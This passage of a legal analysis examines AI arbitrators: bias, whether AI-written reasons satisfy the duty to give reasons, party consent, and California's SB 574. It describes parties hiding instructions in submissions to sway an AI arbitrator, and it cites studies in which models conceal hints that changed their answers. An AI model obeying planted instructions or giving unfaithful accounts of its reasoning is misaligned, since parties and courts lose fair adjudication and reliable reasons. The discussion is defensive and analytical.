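Under section 68 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a challenge based on unfair procedure succeeds only if the unfairness caused the challenger "substantial injustice". An English court applying this test might have upheld the Quebec award. The Privy Council made clear that the challenger need not show that a different outcome was probable, only that the lost argument was reasonably arguable and might well have changed the result. For some failures the injustice is so obvious that the court can infer it.

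Resisting enforcement abroad may be harder than challenging the award at the seat. According to Ohnoutková, a party relying on the Convention must show that the outcome would likely have been different without the breach. A company with a good complaint about surprise may therefore weaken its position if it doesn't bring a challenge at the seat.

An AI system could make this inquiry less speculative. If the provider has kept the exact version it used, an expert could remove the disputed source and rerun the case many times. If the company won most of those runs, it would have strong evidence that the source mattered.

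Under section 73 of the *Arbitration Act 1996*, a party that continues with the arbitration without objecting promptly loses the right to object later, unless it did not know of the problem and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Fleetwood could not have guessed that the arbitrator was emailing the FA. The company's position would be weaker if it knew from the start that the system could search the web and said nothing, although it might still object to a particular source that first appeared in the award. It would do better to ask at the outset for a log of everything the system retrieves. A challenge under section 68 is a last resort, as TSP's *Serious Irregularity* (2025) explains, so a party must first try other remedies, such as asking the tribunal to clarify its award.

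### Would showing the parties a draft help?

Parties who use the AAA's system never see the proposed award. If they did, they could respond to many surprises before the award became final. If the draft cited a price index that nobody had filed, the company could argue that the index covered the wrong region. The parties would also probably notice if the draft cited a case that didn't exist.

Under English law, a tribunal has to tell the parties about a new basis for its decision, but it generally doesn't have to show them each finding it proposes to make. Sharing a whole draft award would also reveal who is winning. The loser would then have a strong reason to attack each paragraph, and the winner would want to reply. If the system then redrafts the award, it may introduce new material that calls for another round of comments.

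A list of the outside facts, sources and authorities that the system proposes to use would solve most of the problem with less argument than a full draft. Estates Gazette's *Leftbank Properties Ltd v Spirit Group Retail Ltd* describes a human arbitrator taking a similar approach in a rent dispute. He planned to make his own inquiries and directed at the start that he would invite the parties to comment on what he found. A full draft would also expose a misread clause or a missed argument, which is the main reason to prefer one.

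A draft or a list won't reveal an influence that the system doesn't record, such as a general bias against builders' invoices learned in training. The arbitrator must also be willing to change the result, and the parties need enough time to respond. Two days would not be a reasonable opportunity to check forty authorities. Disclosure also helps the winner, because under section 73 a party who sees a doubtful source and stays silent will probably lose the right to complain about it.

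### Bias without personal ties

Arbitration deals with bias mainly through disclosure and challenge. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate on AI and the New York Convention, Ast argues that this process assumes a person with a personal history, whereas a model's bias is structural. Replacing one copy of the model with another would not remove that bias.

Structural bias often starts with the training data. Suppose builders lost many past cases because small firms keep poor records. A system trained on those awards might learn to give less weight to builders' claims in general, even when a builder has kept an excellent site diary. Today's disclosure rules would not cover anything the people involved had done.

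If a provider such as the AAA trains a system on its own awards, that system is a poor choice to decide the company's argument that a line of those awards misread a standard clause. An arbitrator who has ruled on the clause before may also be reluctant to change her mind, but the company can find that out and choose someone else.

A provider may also have a financial reason to favor one party. A large developer that puts the provider's clause into thousands of contracts is a valuable customer, while a builder may use the service only once. Human arbitrators face a similar temptation when the same party keeps appointing them. With an AI system, the people who select its training data, write its instructions and decide when to release a new version face that temptation. The parties never meet these people, so the provider should disclose its dealings with each side and any changes it makes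 to the system while a case is pending.

An AI system is easier to test for some kinds of bias than a person. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* quotes the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, who points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge by asking for two decisions in the same case, once with a white defendant and once with a black one. An AI provider can run that test, or change a company's home from Singapore to Ohio. The American Arbitration Association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* likewise argues that AI systems can be auditable in ways that people can't. But swapping details is less useful for detecting a general lean towards owners over builders, because the two have different rights under a contract and the lean is hard to tell apart from a correct reading of the documents.

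Ast and Nappert both doubt that embedded bias alone should block enforcement. Nappert notes that lack of impartiality, whether human or algorithmic, is not in itself a ground for refusal under the Convention. Ast thinks that disclosure and challenge fit AI systems poorly, and that this is a reason to design better procedures. He proposes disclosing the tools, their purpose, the prompts and the human checks. He would also run several independent models and require them to agree, much as a panel of three protects against the bias of a sole arbitrator.

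Nappert is right about the text, but a court may still refuse to enforce a biased award on other grounds. Ohnoutková notes that courts may refuse enforcement on public policy grounds if impartiality was lacking, and cites two commentators who would also consider the ground covering an irregular tribunal or procedure. If the company could prove that the provider had tuned the system to favor frequent customers, a court could refuse enforcement. A general complaint that all models are biased should fail, as the same complaint about human beings would.

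Ast's requirement that models agree is less protective than it sounds. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may agree because they share a bias. He would also need a rule for cases where the models disagree, which are likely to be the close ones.

### Instructions hidden in submissions

A party can also try to create bias by writing text that misleads the system. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* cites a 2021 experiment in which such text reduced the performance of a reading-comprehension program from near-human level to chance. That program was much simpler than current language models, but a dishonest party can exploit the fact that those models follow written instructions. The company's expert report could contain an instruction to favor the company, formatted so that a human reader would never see it.

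Like the arbitrator's emails in *Fleetwood*, a hidden instruction is a private communication with the decision-maker that the other party has no chance to answer. The provider can reduce the risk by converting every document to plain text and showing both sides exactly what the system received. A human reviewer who reads only the system's summary is unlikely to notice anything wrong. If the other party discovers the instruction later, it can challenge the award for fraud under section 68, much as it could under the FAA.

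Parties will also openly tailor their submissions to the AI system, using clear headings and repeating key points. This seems no worse than writing for a tired arbitrator, because the opponent can see the text and reply to it.

### Do people think AI adjudication is fair?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran experiments that later researchers have built on. In 2020 they gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man called John who loses an arbitration over a refund for a $2,500 camera, is denied bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could understand how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

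On a seven-point scale, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.466 points less fair than the human's. A hearing raised ratings by 0.297 points and an understandable decision by 0.305. The gap between human and algorithm did not differ significantly among the three stories, but overall ratings varied considerably from story to story. The study's regression results imply an average rating of about 3.6 for a human arbitrator who refuses the refund and 4.4 for an algorithm that sends John to prison for the maximum term. People may have sympathized more with a disappointed customer than with a bank robber, but the result still suggests that replacing the arbitrator with a machine was not the participants' main objection to the camera case.

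A second experiment in 2021 used only the bail story, with 5,086 people. Participants rated the human 0.578 points fairer than the algorithm. A hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.287 points and an understandable decision raised them by 0.295, with no detectable difference in these effects between human and algorithm. Together the two increases were about as large as the gap, and participants rated an algorithm with both improvements no less fair than a human with neither.

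The researchers also estimated how much different beliefs contributed to the gap. Doubts about whether John had a voice accounted for only 2% of it, and doubts about whether the decision-maker understood his perspective accounted for 12%. Beliefs about thoroughness accounted for 27.3% and beliefs about accuracy for 29.3%. The researchers acknowledge that these estimates depend on strong statistical assumptions. If the estimates are roughly right, the gap could shrink as people come to see AI systems as accurate.

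More recent work complicates the picture:

- *Ruled by robots* (2024) reports an online experiment on redistributing money. More than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, yet participants regarded the humans' decisions more favorably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and ideas of fairness.
- Locci and Massoni (2025), in *Judged by Robots*, used a game in which players could face punishment for contributing too little to a common pot. Players found human and algorithmic punishments similarly fair, except that they thought better of humans who chose a milder penalty.
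- Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asked 264 people to rate a legal decision. Participants rated it significantly less fair when they believed an AI judge had made it, but a joint human and AI decision did about as well as a human one.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study for AI-drafted awards. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, covered sentencing, bail and arbitration, and compared a human, an algorithm, and a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. Overall, human review eliminated the gap in perceived fairness between the human and the algorithm, but it only reduced the gap among Black liberals. More thorough review made little difference, since even minimal scrutiny was enough. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes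 a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

Most of these participants were onlookers judging a stranger's case. A builder owed $90,000 might react differently, and winning or losing may affect how fair the process feels. In interviews for the study *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), one participant directly linked feeling heard to whether the result had gone their way.

The experiments also show that a party can feel heard without being judged correctly. John's hearing made the process seem fairer, but he lost with or without one, and nothing in the story indicated that his words had affected the decision. A provider could achieve a similar effect with a polite chat window whose contents never reach the system. To find out whether the system considered the builder's evidence, an expert could remove the site diary from the file and run the case again. If the diary was important and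 the result never changes, the system probably gave it no weight.

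## Can reasons written by AI satisfy the duty to give reasons?

Reasons written by AI can probably satisfy the duty in most countries, because the duty is easy to meet. Language models are good at writing explanations the parties can follow, and courts check that an award contains one but rarely check that it gives the real basis for the decision. This matters for AI because experiments show that the reasons a model gives can leave out what changed its answer. Judges' written reasons can also leave out what led to their decision.

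### When an award needs reasons

Arbitrators in common law countries such as England traditionally did not have to explain their awards, while those in most of continental Europe did. According to the International Law Association's *Reasoning of Arbitral Decisions* (2022), the two traditions have since converged. Most laws now require reasons unless the parties agree to do without them. Article 31(2) of the Model Law and section 52 of the English Arbitration Act 1996 both follow this rule, and neither requires reasons for an award that only records a settlement. Italy and Spain, however, do not let the parties waive the requirement.

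U.S. federal law does not require arbitrators to give reasons. A "standard" award states only the result. Parties can ask for a "reasoned award", although McArthur and Travis (2025) point out that neither statutes nor arbitration rules define the term. If neither the warehouse clause nor the rules it adopted called for reasons, the engineer in New York could award the builder $75,000 in a single sentence. Arbitrus, which gives reasons only in some cases, is consistent with this practice.

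The strictest rules apply to claims by foreign investors against states under the ICSID Convention, a 1965 treaty. An ICSID award must state its reasons, and it can be annulled if it doesn't. The parties cannot waive this requirement; the treaty's drafters considered allowing waiver and rejected it. One ICSID annulment committee later explained that a tribunal would lose legitimacy if it could strike down a government's act without explaining why the act was unlawful.

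Few national laws make missing reasons a ground for annulling a commercial award. Elsewhere, the losing party has to rely on another ground, for example that the tribunal ignored one of its claims or departed from an agreed procedure that required reasons. The New York Convention also does not list missing reasons among its grounds for refusing enforcement.

### How little the law asks for

Even where the duty applies, a court generally asks only whether reasons exist. They can be brief, unconvincing or wrong. A tribunal need not answer every argument or cite any authority, and it can adopt whole passages from an earlier award. In a dispute between two states, the International Court of Justice once upheld an award that disposed of one of its two questions in a single sentence.

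Brief reasons may not satisfy the duty in an important dispute. Two Māori communities in New Zealand spent 13 days before a panel arguing over ancestral land, and the panel split the land equally in an award with five paragraphs of reasoning. The Court of Appeal annulled the award because the reasons did not match the importance of the dispute.

American courts have been more forgiving. McArthur (2024), in *But Is It Reasoned?*, criticizes three appeals court rulings that accepted awards he thinks contain no reasons. In *Cat Charter*, a couple had paid a boatbuilder $2 million and still had no finished boat. The parties had asked for a reasoned award. The arbitrators gave the couple about $1.9 million and explained only that the couple had proved two of their claims "by the greater weight of the evidence". The court held that a reasoned award needs only something more than a bare result.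 In *Rain*, a dispute over the price of an industrial product, the arbitrator summarized each side's position and announced the winner. According to McArthur, the arbitrator had copied the summaries from the losing party's draft award.

An AI system would easily meet this standard. It could also pass McArthur's stricter proposed test, which requires the award to explain why the arbitrator preferred one side's position on every claim or defense that could have changed the outcome. The human arbitrator in the third case, *Tully*, heard 16 claims over 17 days and produced a list of dollar amounts, whereas a language model can write a page on each of 16 claims in minutes.

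### What the reasons are for

Lawyers usually give four justifications for requiring reasons, and an AI-written text serves some of them better than others.

One is that writing disciplines the person who decides. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes the expectation that judges who must write reasons will think more carefully and keep closer to the law. Justice Sheehan relied on this effect in the Quebec case, and judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write" when they cannot justify their first conclusion on paper. If an AI system writes the engineer's award, she loses that check and has to test the draft deliberately instead. The system may get some of the benefit if it works through the evidence before settling on a figure, but not if it picks the figure first and then writes a defense of it.

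Reasons also show the loser that somebody considered its case, which makes it more likely to pay voluntarily. AI text can do this by addressing each of the company's arguments, but its thoroughness is weaker evidence that anyone considered them. A Paris court once cited an award's 247 pages and 1,417 paragraphs as a sign of diligent and careful reasoning. That inference was sensible when a person had to write every page, but an AI system can produce 247 pages whether or not the company's arguments affected the result.

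Who wrote the reasons matters less to a reviewing court. A judge can see from the award whether it skipped a counterclaim or ordered something nobody asked for. Reasons are so important to court review that, under English law, parties who agree to dispense with them also give up any appeal on a point of law.

Finally, reasons guide future conduct. Commercial awards are often confidential, so their reasons mainly guide the parties, but that guidance can be valuable. If the builder learns from the award that he lost $15,000 because he poured part of the floor in freezing weather, he knows what to change on his next job. The stated reason helps him only if it affected the decision. If the system ruled against him because of his untidy paperwork, he could wait for warmer weather next time and still lose.

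### Do a model's reasons explain its answer?

Researchers call a model's explanation "faithful" if it reports what influenced the answer. Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have found ways to test whether it is.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a planted hint, such as a suggestion that the user favored a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, he checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Over 41,832 runs, the models' disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Young notes that earlier tests found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

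For arbitration, it matters even more where the models mentioned the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary thinking but only 28.6% of the text they gave as their answer. Young concludes that the models recognize the hint's influence but systematically suppress mention of it. Part of the gap may exist because answers to multiple-choice questions are often short. But an award corresponds to the answer, so the parties would read the less complete text.

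The preliminary thinking may not be available for comparison. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested a commercial model on human rights cases and notes that the developer charged for a substantial amount of hidden reasoning but never disclosed it. An arbitration provider that builds its service on such a model may be unable to see that reasoning either.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) reports a test closer to legal work. The researchers kept the facts of a case the same, changed the legal authority the model had to apply, and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, a model might decide whether a prisoner's treatment violated the right to private life, and then whether the same treatment violated the ban on torture. The test covered seven models, usually with thirty cases per model for each comparison.

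The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. In the main comparison of human rights cases, however, changing the authority changed the verdict only 31.0% to 58.6% of the time, depending on the model. Some of the unchanged verdicts were surely right, since the same facts may violate neither article. But rewording the question without changing the law or facts altered 13.8% to 23.3% of the verdicts.

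A smaller test on confidentiality agreements avoids the problem of two questions with the same right answer. The models had to say whether an agreement contained a particular obligation. In twelve cases per model, the correct answer was yes for one obligation and no for the other, so a model that read the agreement correctly had to change its answer. The models did so in only 50.0% to 66.7% of these cases. They may have been bad at reading contracts as well as unfaithful, because giving the same answer to both questions means getting one of them wrong.

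These results show that naming a clause is poor evidence that the clause decided the case. They do not show how often the best current systems name a clause that did not decide the case, because Sadhu and colleagues tested openly available models, most of them small. The kind of task also matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. If the system has to calculate the repair cost from forty measurements, its written working probably produced the figure. Its explanation of why it accepted the company's expert evidence deserves more suspicion, because it could have reached that conclusion without the explanation.

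### Judges rationalize too

*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), which reports the original war crimes experiment, also examined the reasons the federal judges gave. Sympathy for the defendant had influenced their decisions more than precedent. Yet the judges wrote about precedent, other legal points and policy, and never mentioned the defendant's character. Their reasons were unfaithful by the standard researchers apply to AI models.

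*Judge AI* reports that three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after writing an explanation that pointed towards upholding it. GPT-4o made no such mistake in 100 decisions. The judges had less than an hour for a complicated case, so a careful arbitrator should do better.

Judges may not always be rationalizing a hidden sympathy when they give reasons. Klerman and Spamann's later study, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), found no such sympathy, but it also found at best weak evidence that the law affected the outcome. Reasons that cite the law may therefore not explain the decision.

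This evidence makes it hard to reject AI-written reasons just because they may be rationalizations, but they could still do harm. A model's unstated preference could affect every case it decides, rather than only the cases one judge hears. A model could also pick up such preferences from the human decisions it is trained on. *Judge AI* points out that judges leave sympathy out of their published opinions, so a model trained on those opinions would not learn about it from the text but could pick up a statistical link between the type of defendant and the result. The model could then write respectable legal reasons for a preference it had learned from the outcomes.

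### Does reasoning need someone who knows?

In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate on the New York Convention, Sophie Nappert and Federico Ast disagree about whether a machine can give reasons. Nappert argues that reasoning is closely linked to knowledge, and that knowledge requires someone who knows. She describes legal knowledge in particular as an activity of the mind that no set of directions can capture. She questions whether AI "knows" anything, and therefore whether what it writes is reasoning.

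Ast thinks the real danger is that a model will produce reasons the evidence does not support, which he considers just as bad when a senior partner does it. He also argues that a ban on machine-written reasons would be unworkable now that every word processor offers AI drafting, since nobody could say how much help makes a text machine-written. He would judge the integrity of the reasoning regardless of who or what produced it.

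Suppose that the engineer and an AI system write identical awards in the warehouse case. Both deduct $15,000 because the site diary shows that the builder poured part of the floor in freezing weather. The builder can follow both equally well, and a court can check both for the same gaps. If only the engineer's award contains reasons, nobody can tell by reading an award whether it complies with Article 31(2). Courts apply the duty to give reasons by reading the award, and in *Rain* the court was satisfied with passages that the losing party had drafted. Nappert's view would require courts to investigate the author's mind instead.

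It would also give odd results for human authors. An engineer could write a third identical award after docking the builder $15,000 because she disliked his lawyer, then finding the diary entry to justify it. She knows things, and a court that saw only her award would accept it. But her stated reason would be as unrelated to her decision as the worst machine-written one.

The identical awards also raise a problem for Ast's test. Suppose both say that the diary was more reliable than the expert report because the foreman made his entries on the day. The engineer is reporting a comparison she made, and her statement is false if she never made it, but the AI system may have written the same sentence because awards usually contain one like it. Rerunning the case without the diary might show that the diary did not affect the decision, however sound the argument looked. Ast's test is therefore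 easy to apply only if "integrity" means that the argument is valid and the evidence supports it. If it also means that the argument produced the decision, readers cannot tell from the text alone whether an award passes.

Asking a second AI system to check the text might not help much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, models that graded legal reasoning agreed with one another far more than with trained human graders, and they overrated the hardest step.

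The best legal argument for requiring more than sound written reasons rests on the wording of the duty. Under the ICSID Convention, for instance, an award must state "the reasons upon which it is based", and an explanation that played no part in the decision doesn't fit that description. An article on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog about enforcing AI-assisted awards similarly argues that AI output is "probabilistic rather than deliberative" and that an award may read as reasoned without being so. But courts have never held human arbitrators to this standard, and it is hard to see how they could without questioning arbitrators about their deliberations.

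Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of explanation. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *AI as an Arbitrator* (2024) treats the difficulty of seeing inside a model as an obstacle to reasoned awards, and warns that more explainable systems may be less accurate. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which discusses credit scoring, distinguishes an account of how a model transformed its data from a legal justification, which connects the facts of the case to the relevant rules. Arbitration law calls for the legal justification, and human arbitrators are not expected to describe what happened in their brains.

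Ast therefore has the better answer on the duty to give reasons, and Nappert's concern belongs with the personal mandate, where it is stronger. Ast himself accepts that signing an award implies having thought about it, and that an arbitrator who signs an AI system's draft without evaluating the merits breaks that implied promise. The Quebec court likewise treated the invented authorities as a sign that the arbitrator had not done his job, not as a lack of reasons. If the engineer tests the AI system's draft against the evidence and agrees with it, she can adopt its reasons as her own, as tribunals already do with passages from earlier awards.

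### If the parties could have had no reasons at all

A party that agreed to an award without reasons seems poorly placed to complain that a machine wrote the reasons it received. It bargained for a figure and got one, and the added explanation deprived it of nothing. A rule against machine-written reasons would also have a perverse effect in such cases, because an arbitrator could protect her award by deleting the reasons.

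The strongest reply is that a misleading explanation can be worse than none. If the company receives only an order to pay $75,000, it knows it has not been told why. But if the order comes with ten persuasive pages of reasons, the company may pay, or let the three-month deadline for a challenge pass, because of an argument that had nothing to do with the result.

It also matters why the parties waived reasons. The International Law Association gives the example of "look-sniff" arbitration, in which a specialist examines a commodity and rules on its quality. The traders can do without reasons because they trust the specialist's judgment. Parties who accept an unexplained figure from a named engineer are relying on her more than usual, so their waiver is no evidence that they would accept one from a machine.

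A party that waives reasons should therefore be unable to complain that AI-written reasons aren't real reasons, but should still be able to complain that the chosen arbitrator never decided the case. Parties who waive reasons usually do so to save time and money, a motive that is much weaker when an AI system can draft the reasons for almost nothing.

Parties who did ask for reasons have one more argument. Under American law, McArthur explains, an arbitrator who doesn't give the reasons they requested exceeds her powers, which is a ground for annulment. After *Cat Charter*, though, almost any fluent explanation would satisfy the court. If the builder and the company want the engineer's own reasons, they should write that into the clause, because if it contains only the word "reasoned", a court will probably accept reasons from any source.

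## Which legal obstacles can the parties' agreement remove?

If the parties expressly agree to let an AI system decide their dispute, they can no longer object that the wrong decision-maker decided it, and some complaints about procedure become weaker. Their agreement cannot override a law that requires a human arbitrator, and it cannot bind a court that finds the award contrary to public policy. New legislation also limits what parties can agree to. California has banned arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, and from December 2027 the European Union will regulate AI systems that help to decide arbitrations.

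Suppose the builder and the Singapore company rewrite their clause to name an AI system, instead of an engineer, as the only decision-maker. The new clause also says that no human will review the decision and that neither party may challenge it on the ground that a machine made it. The system orders the company to pay $75,000, and the company refuses.

### What consent does to each ground in Article V

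In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate on AI and the New York Convention, Sophie Nappert says that such an agreement is valid, subject to mandatory law, meaning rules that parties cannot set aside. She says it can override only the five grounds for refusal in Article V(1) of the Convention, not the two in Article V(2), which are non-arbitrable subjects and public policy.

Most of the grounds in Article V(1) protect the parties, who can usually waive their own protection. Article V(2) protects the state whose courts have to enforce the award, and the parties cannot waive that protection because the state is not a party to their contract. Some of the grounds in Article V(1) also apply despite the parties' consent.

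Consent is most effective against the objection that the tribunal was irregular. Under Article V(1)(d), a court compares the tribunal with the parties' agreement, and it looks to the law of the place of arbitration only if they had no agreement on the point. The company agreed to an AI system and got one. Under the clause, it would be irregular for the provider to let a human change the figure or to use a different model from the one named. Federico Ast applies the same test to rubber-stamping, which he considers a ground for refusal under Article V(1)(d) because the parties did not get the process they were promised. Parties who were promised a decision by a machine cannot make that complaint.

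The clause helps much less if the company argues that the arbitration agreement is invalid, because an agreement cannot establish its own validity. A court judges its validity under the law the parties chose for it or, if they chose none, the law of the country where the arbitrator made the award. If that law does not allow a machine to arbitrate, a clause that clearly names one makes the company's argument stronger. The parties can reduce this risk by choosing a more permissive law to govern the agreement.

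Annulment at the seat is a bigger gap in Nappert's rule. If a Dutch court annulled the decision because the arbitrator was not a natural person, as Pietro Ortolani warns it could, courts abroad could refuse enforcement under Article V(1)(e) whatever the parties had agreed. Comparing the Model Law with the Convention shows how courts can reach different results on the same clause. Under the Model Law, a court deciding whether to annul an irregular tribunal's award also starts from the parties' agreement, but disregards it where it conflicts with a mandatory rule of the seat. Article V(1)(d) of the Convention has no such exception. Nappert's words "subject to mandatory laws" cover this situation, but they make her rule much narrower than it seems.

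Consent weakens the right to be heard but does not remove it. If the parties agree to a documents-only procedure with short deadlines, the company cannot later complain that its site manager could not testify orally. But a party that accepts an AI decision does not waive its right to a decision based on the full file. If the system failed to load the company's expert report, that failure violated the company's right to be heard.

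Even an explicit waiver of the right to be heard may fail. Article 18 of the Model Law guarantees equal treatment and a full opportunity to present one's case, and it limits the parties' freedom to design the procedure. The duty of fairness in section 33 of the English Arbitration Act is also mandatory. A waiver signed years before the dispute is a poor basis for excusing unfairness, since the parties could not have known what they were giving up.

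An objection that the decision went beyond the mandate has little to do with who decided, so consent to a machine leaves it standing.

The waiver of challenges is the least reliable part of the clause. In *Hall Street*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that parties cannot add grounds of review to those in the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *Carolyn Burton v. Class Counsel and Party to Arb* that parties cannot remove grounds either. That case was a dispute among lawyers over how an arbitrator had divided their fees. A companion ruling, *Wal-Mart Wage & Hour Employment Practices Litigation v. Class Counsel* (2013), states that parties may not waive or eliminate review under section 10 of the FAA.

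Some countries let parties waive the right to seek annulment. Swiss law allows this when all the parties are based abroad, and French law allows it in international arbitration. Courts in other countries can still refuse to enforce the award under Article V.

### Can consent answer a public policy objection?

Of the two grounds in Article V(2), the company would rely on public policy. The other ground, that the subject of the dispute cannot be arbitrated, hardly matters here. Courts accept that arbitrators can decide construction debts, and replacing the engineer with a machine does not change the subject of the dispute.

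Nappert is right that parties cannot waive public policy, but their consent still affects whether an award is contrary to it. Courts ask whether enforcing the award would violate the basic principles of their legal order. Enforcement might do so if a company had never agreed to let an AI system decide the dispute, but a violation is harder to see if the company's own lawyers negotiated that agreement.

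Ast comes close to this view. He would not second-guess genuine, informed consent that sophisticated parties gave before the dispute, because he does not want public policy to become "a paternalistic override". He would reserve the public policy ground for parties who could not understand what they were accepting. Ortolani puts less weight on consent, because mandatory law may bar parties from handing the whole decision to a machine. He leaves open whether a court could then refuse enforcement on public policy grounds, and calls the question uncharted territory.

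*Public Policy and the Enforcement of AI-Generated Arbitral Awards*, in the Journal of International Arbitration, names three main concerns: the requirement that arbitrators be natural persons, the need for reasons, and algorithmic bias. It concludes that party autonomy could in principle accommodate AI but that significant obstacles remain. These concerns differ in weight as matters of public policy. Many countries enforce awards that contain no reasons, so machine-written reasons can hardly be more objectionable than none. Proven bias towards one side would be an equally good ground for refusing enforcement whether the arbitrator was an AI or a human.

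The natural-person requirement is harder to classify. France imposes it on domestic arbitration but not on international arbitration, which suggests that even a state with such a rule may not consider it a basic principle that foreign awards must respect. The Dutch rule has no such exception, but it could be mandatory in Dutch arbitrations and still fall outside the narrow public policy that Dutch courts apply to foreign awards.

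Judges' statements about AI in their own courts point the other way. On 3 June 2026 India's Supreme Court published 57 draft regulations that would require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment". A month later it condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI and said that AI may be used only to assist adjudication. In *Beyond the Courtroom*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the lawyers Pavitra Singh and Sambhav Sharma argue that arbitration should not adopt these court regulations wholesale. They reason that a court is a single public institution, whereas in arbitration lawyers, tribunals and arbitral institutions use AI for different purposes and owe different duties.

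If the builder tried to collect in Mumbai, the company could still cite the drafts as evidence of Indian public policy. The builder's best answer would be that litigants cannot choose their judge, so a rule protecting them from an imposed decision-maker has less force when both sides chose the decision-maker.

No court has refused to enforce a foreign award because of AI in any reported case. The Quebec annulment concerned a domestic award and did not involve the Convention, and *LaPaglia v. Valve* was resolved on jurisdictional grounds. Predictions about public policy therefore rest on cases about human arbitrators, in which courts have rarely refused enforcement. Given that record, a company that knowingly chose an AI system will probably struggle to persuade a court that its own choice was intolerable. Its chances improve if the enforcing state has passed a law against such arrangements.

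### California's ban on delegation

Governor Gavin Newsom signed such a law, Senate Bill 574, on 30 September 2026. It adds section 1282.1 to California's arbitration statute, effective 1 January 2027. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. Arbitrators also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record unless they tell the parties beforehand and, as far as practical, let them comment.

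The section has no exception for parties who agree to delegation, and it does not state what happens to an award if the arbitrator breaks the rule. The Governor of California's signing announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists the bill among protections for workers and summarizes only its rule for lawyers.

The bill's January version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), also made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of the award. It barred them from letting AI replace their independent analysis and from delegating any task that "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' guideline uses the same phrase. ComplexDiscovery's *California lawmakers have days to decide* reports that the Assembly Appropriations Committee deleted all of these provisions from the bill on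 13 August.

Lawyers will disagree about what the deletions mean. Someone defending an award could argue that the legislature considered banning every influential use of AI and decided against it. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), the analysis for an earlier hearing, described the longer list as using "various synonyms" for delegating. On that view, the deletions only removed repetition, and the remaining sentence is as broad as the old list.

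This matters most for AI-drafted awards. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* concluded from earlier drafts of the bill that arbitrations based in California could not use the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator. According to ComplexDiscovery, the shortened text leaves unclear whether approving an AI system's draft counts as delegation. The AAA's rules will make delegation hard to deny because they call the AI's output a "preliminary decision". An arbitrator who reaches her own view first and uses AI only to write it up has a better defense.

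The AAA opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. In the passage that the Assembly committee quotes, the AAA warned that the safeguards should not "inadvertently impede innovation or the responsible adoption of new technologies". It cited its own standards and its guidance for arbitrators but did not mention its AI arbitrator. In August, the legislature shortened the section on arbitrators but kept the sentence that threatens the AAA's AI arbitrator.

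#### What happens to an award that breaks the rule?

California's general rules on annulment partly fill the gap. The Ninth Circuit (2010) quotes the statutory list of grounds, which includes arbitrator conduct "contrary to the provisions of this title" that substantially prejudiced a party's rights. Section 1282.1 is part of that title. Under the state's ethics standards for arbitrators, in California Courts' *California Rules of Court 2026* (2026), breaches of the duties they impose may similarly justify annulment if they caused substantial prejudice.

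A losing party would therefore probably have to show that the delegation harmed it. That would be difficult for a company that had asked for AI drafting and received it, so consent could matter even though the ban has no exception for it. The company might do better to argue that the arbitrator exceeded her powers, because that ground does not require substantial prejudice.

The builder could not rely on the clause alone to show that the company had waived the ban on delegation. In *Roussos v. Roussos*, two brothers were fighting over the management of family companies, and one of them made a timely demand that the arbitrator step aside. A California appeals court held that parties cannot contract away the statute's protections, and it reversed the judgment confirming the award. A court could treat the ban on delegation as one of those protections. The builder might reasonably reply that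 a party needs protection from an arbitrator it distrusts but not from a procedure it requested, though the wording of section 1282.1 does not support that distinction.

#### What if the parties name the machine themselves?

Section 1282.1 regulates what "an arbitrator" does. If the parties' clause names an AI system as the arbitrator, no human arbitrator delegates anything. Read literally, the section therefore lets the parties use an AI system instead of a human arbitrator, even though it forbids a human arbitrator to delegate part of the work.

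A court would be reluctant to accept this literal reading. In a statement to Reuters quoted by ComplexDiscovery, Senator Tom Umberg, who wrote the bill, said the state needed to ensure that "real people, not algorithms, are making legal decisions". The literal reading would also help the builder very little. If the system is not an arbitrator, the ban does not apply, but the builder cannot use the provisions for confirming an arbitrator's award. If it is an arbitrator, the ban forbids it to delegate its decisions to generative AI, which is absurd when the arbitrator is itself generative AI.

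The ban applies to generative AI, which it defines as a system that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images, resembling its training data. It therefore does not cover a conventional program that multiplies the damaged area by an agreed repair rate.

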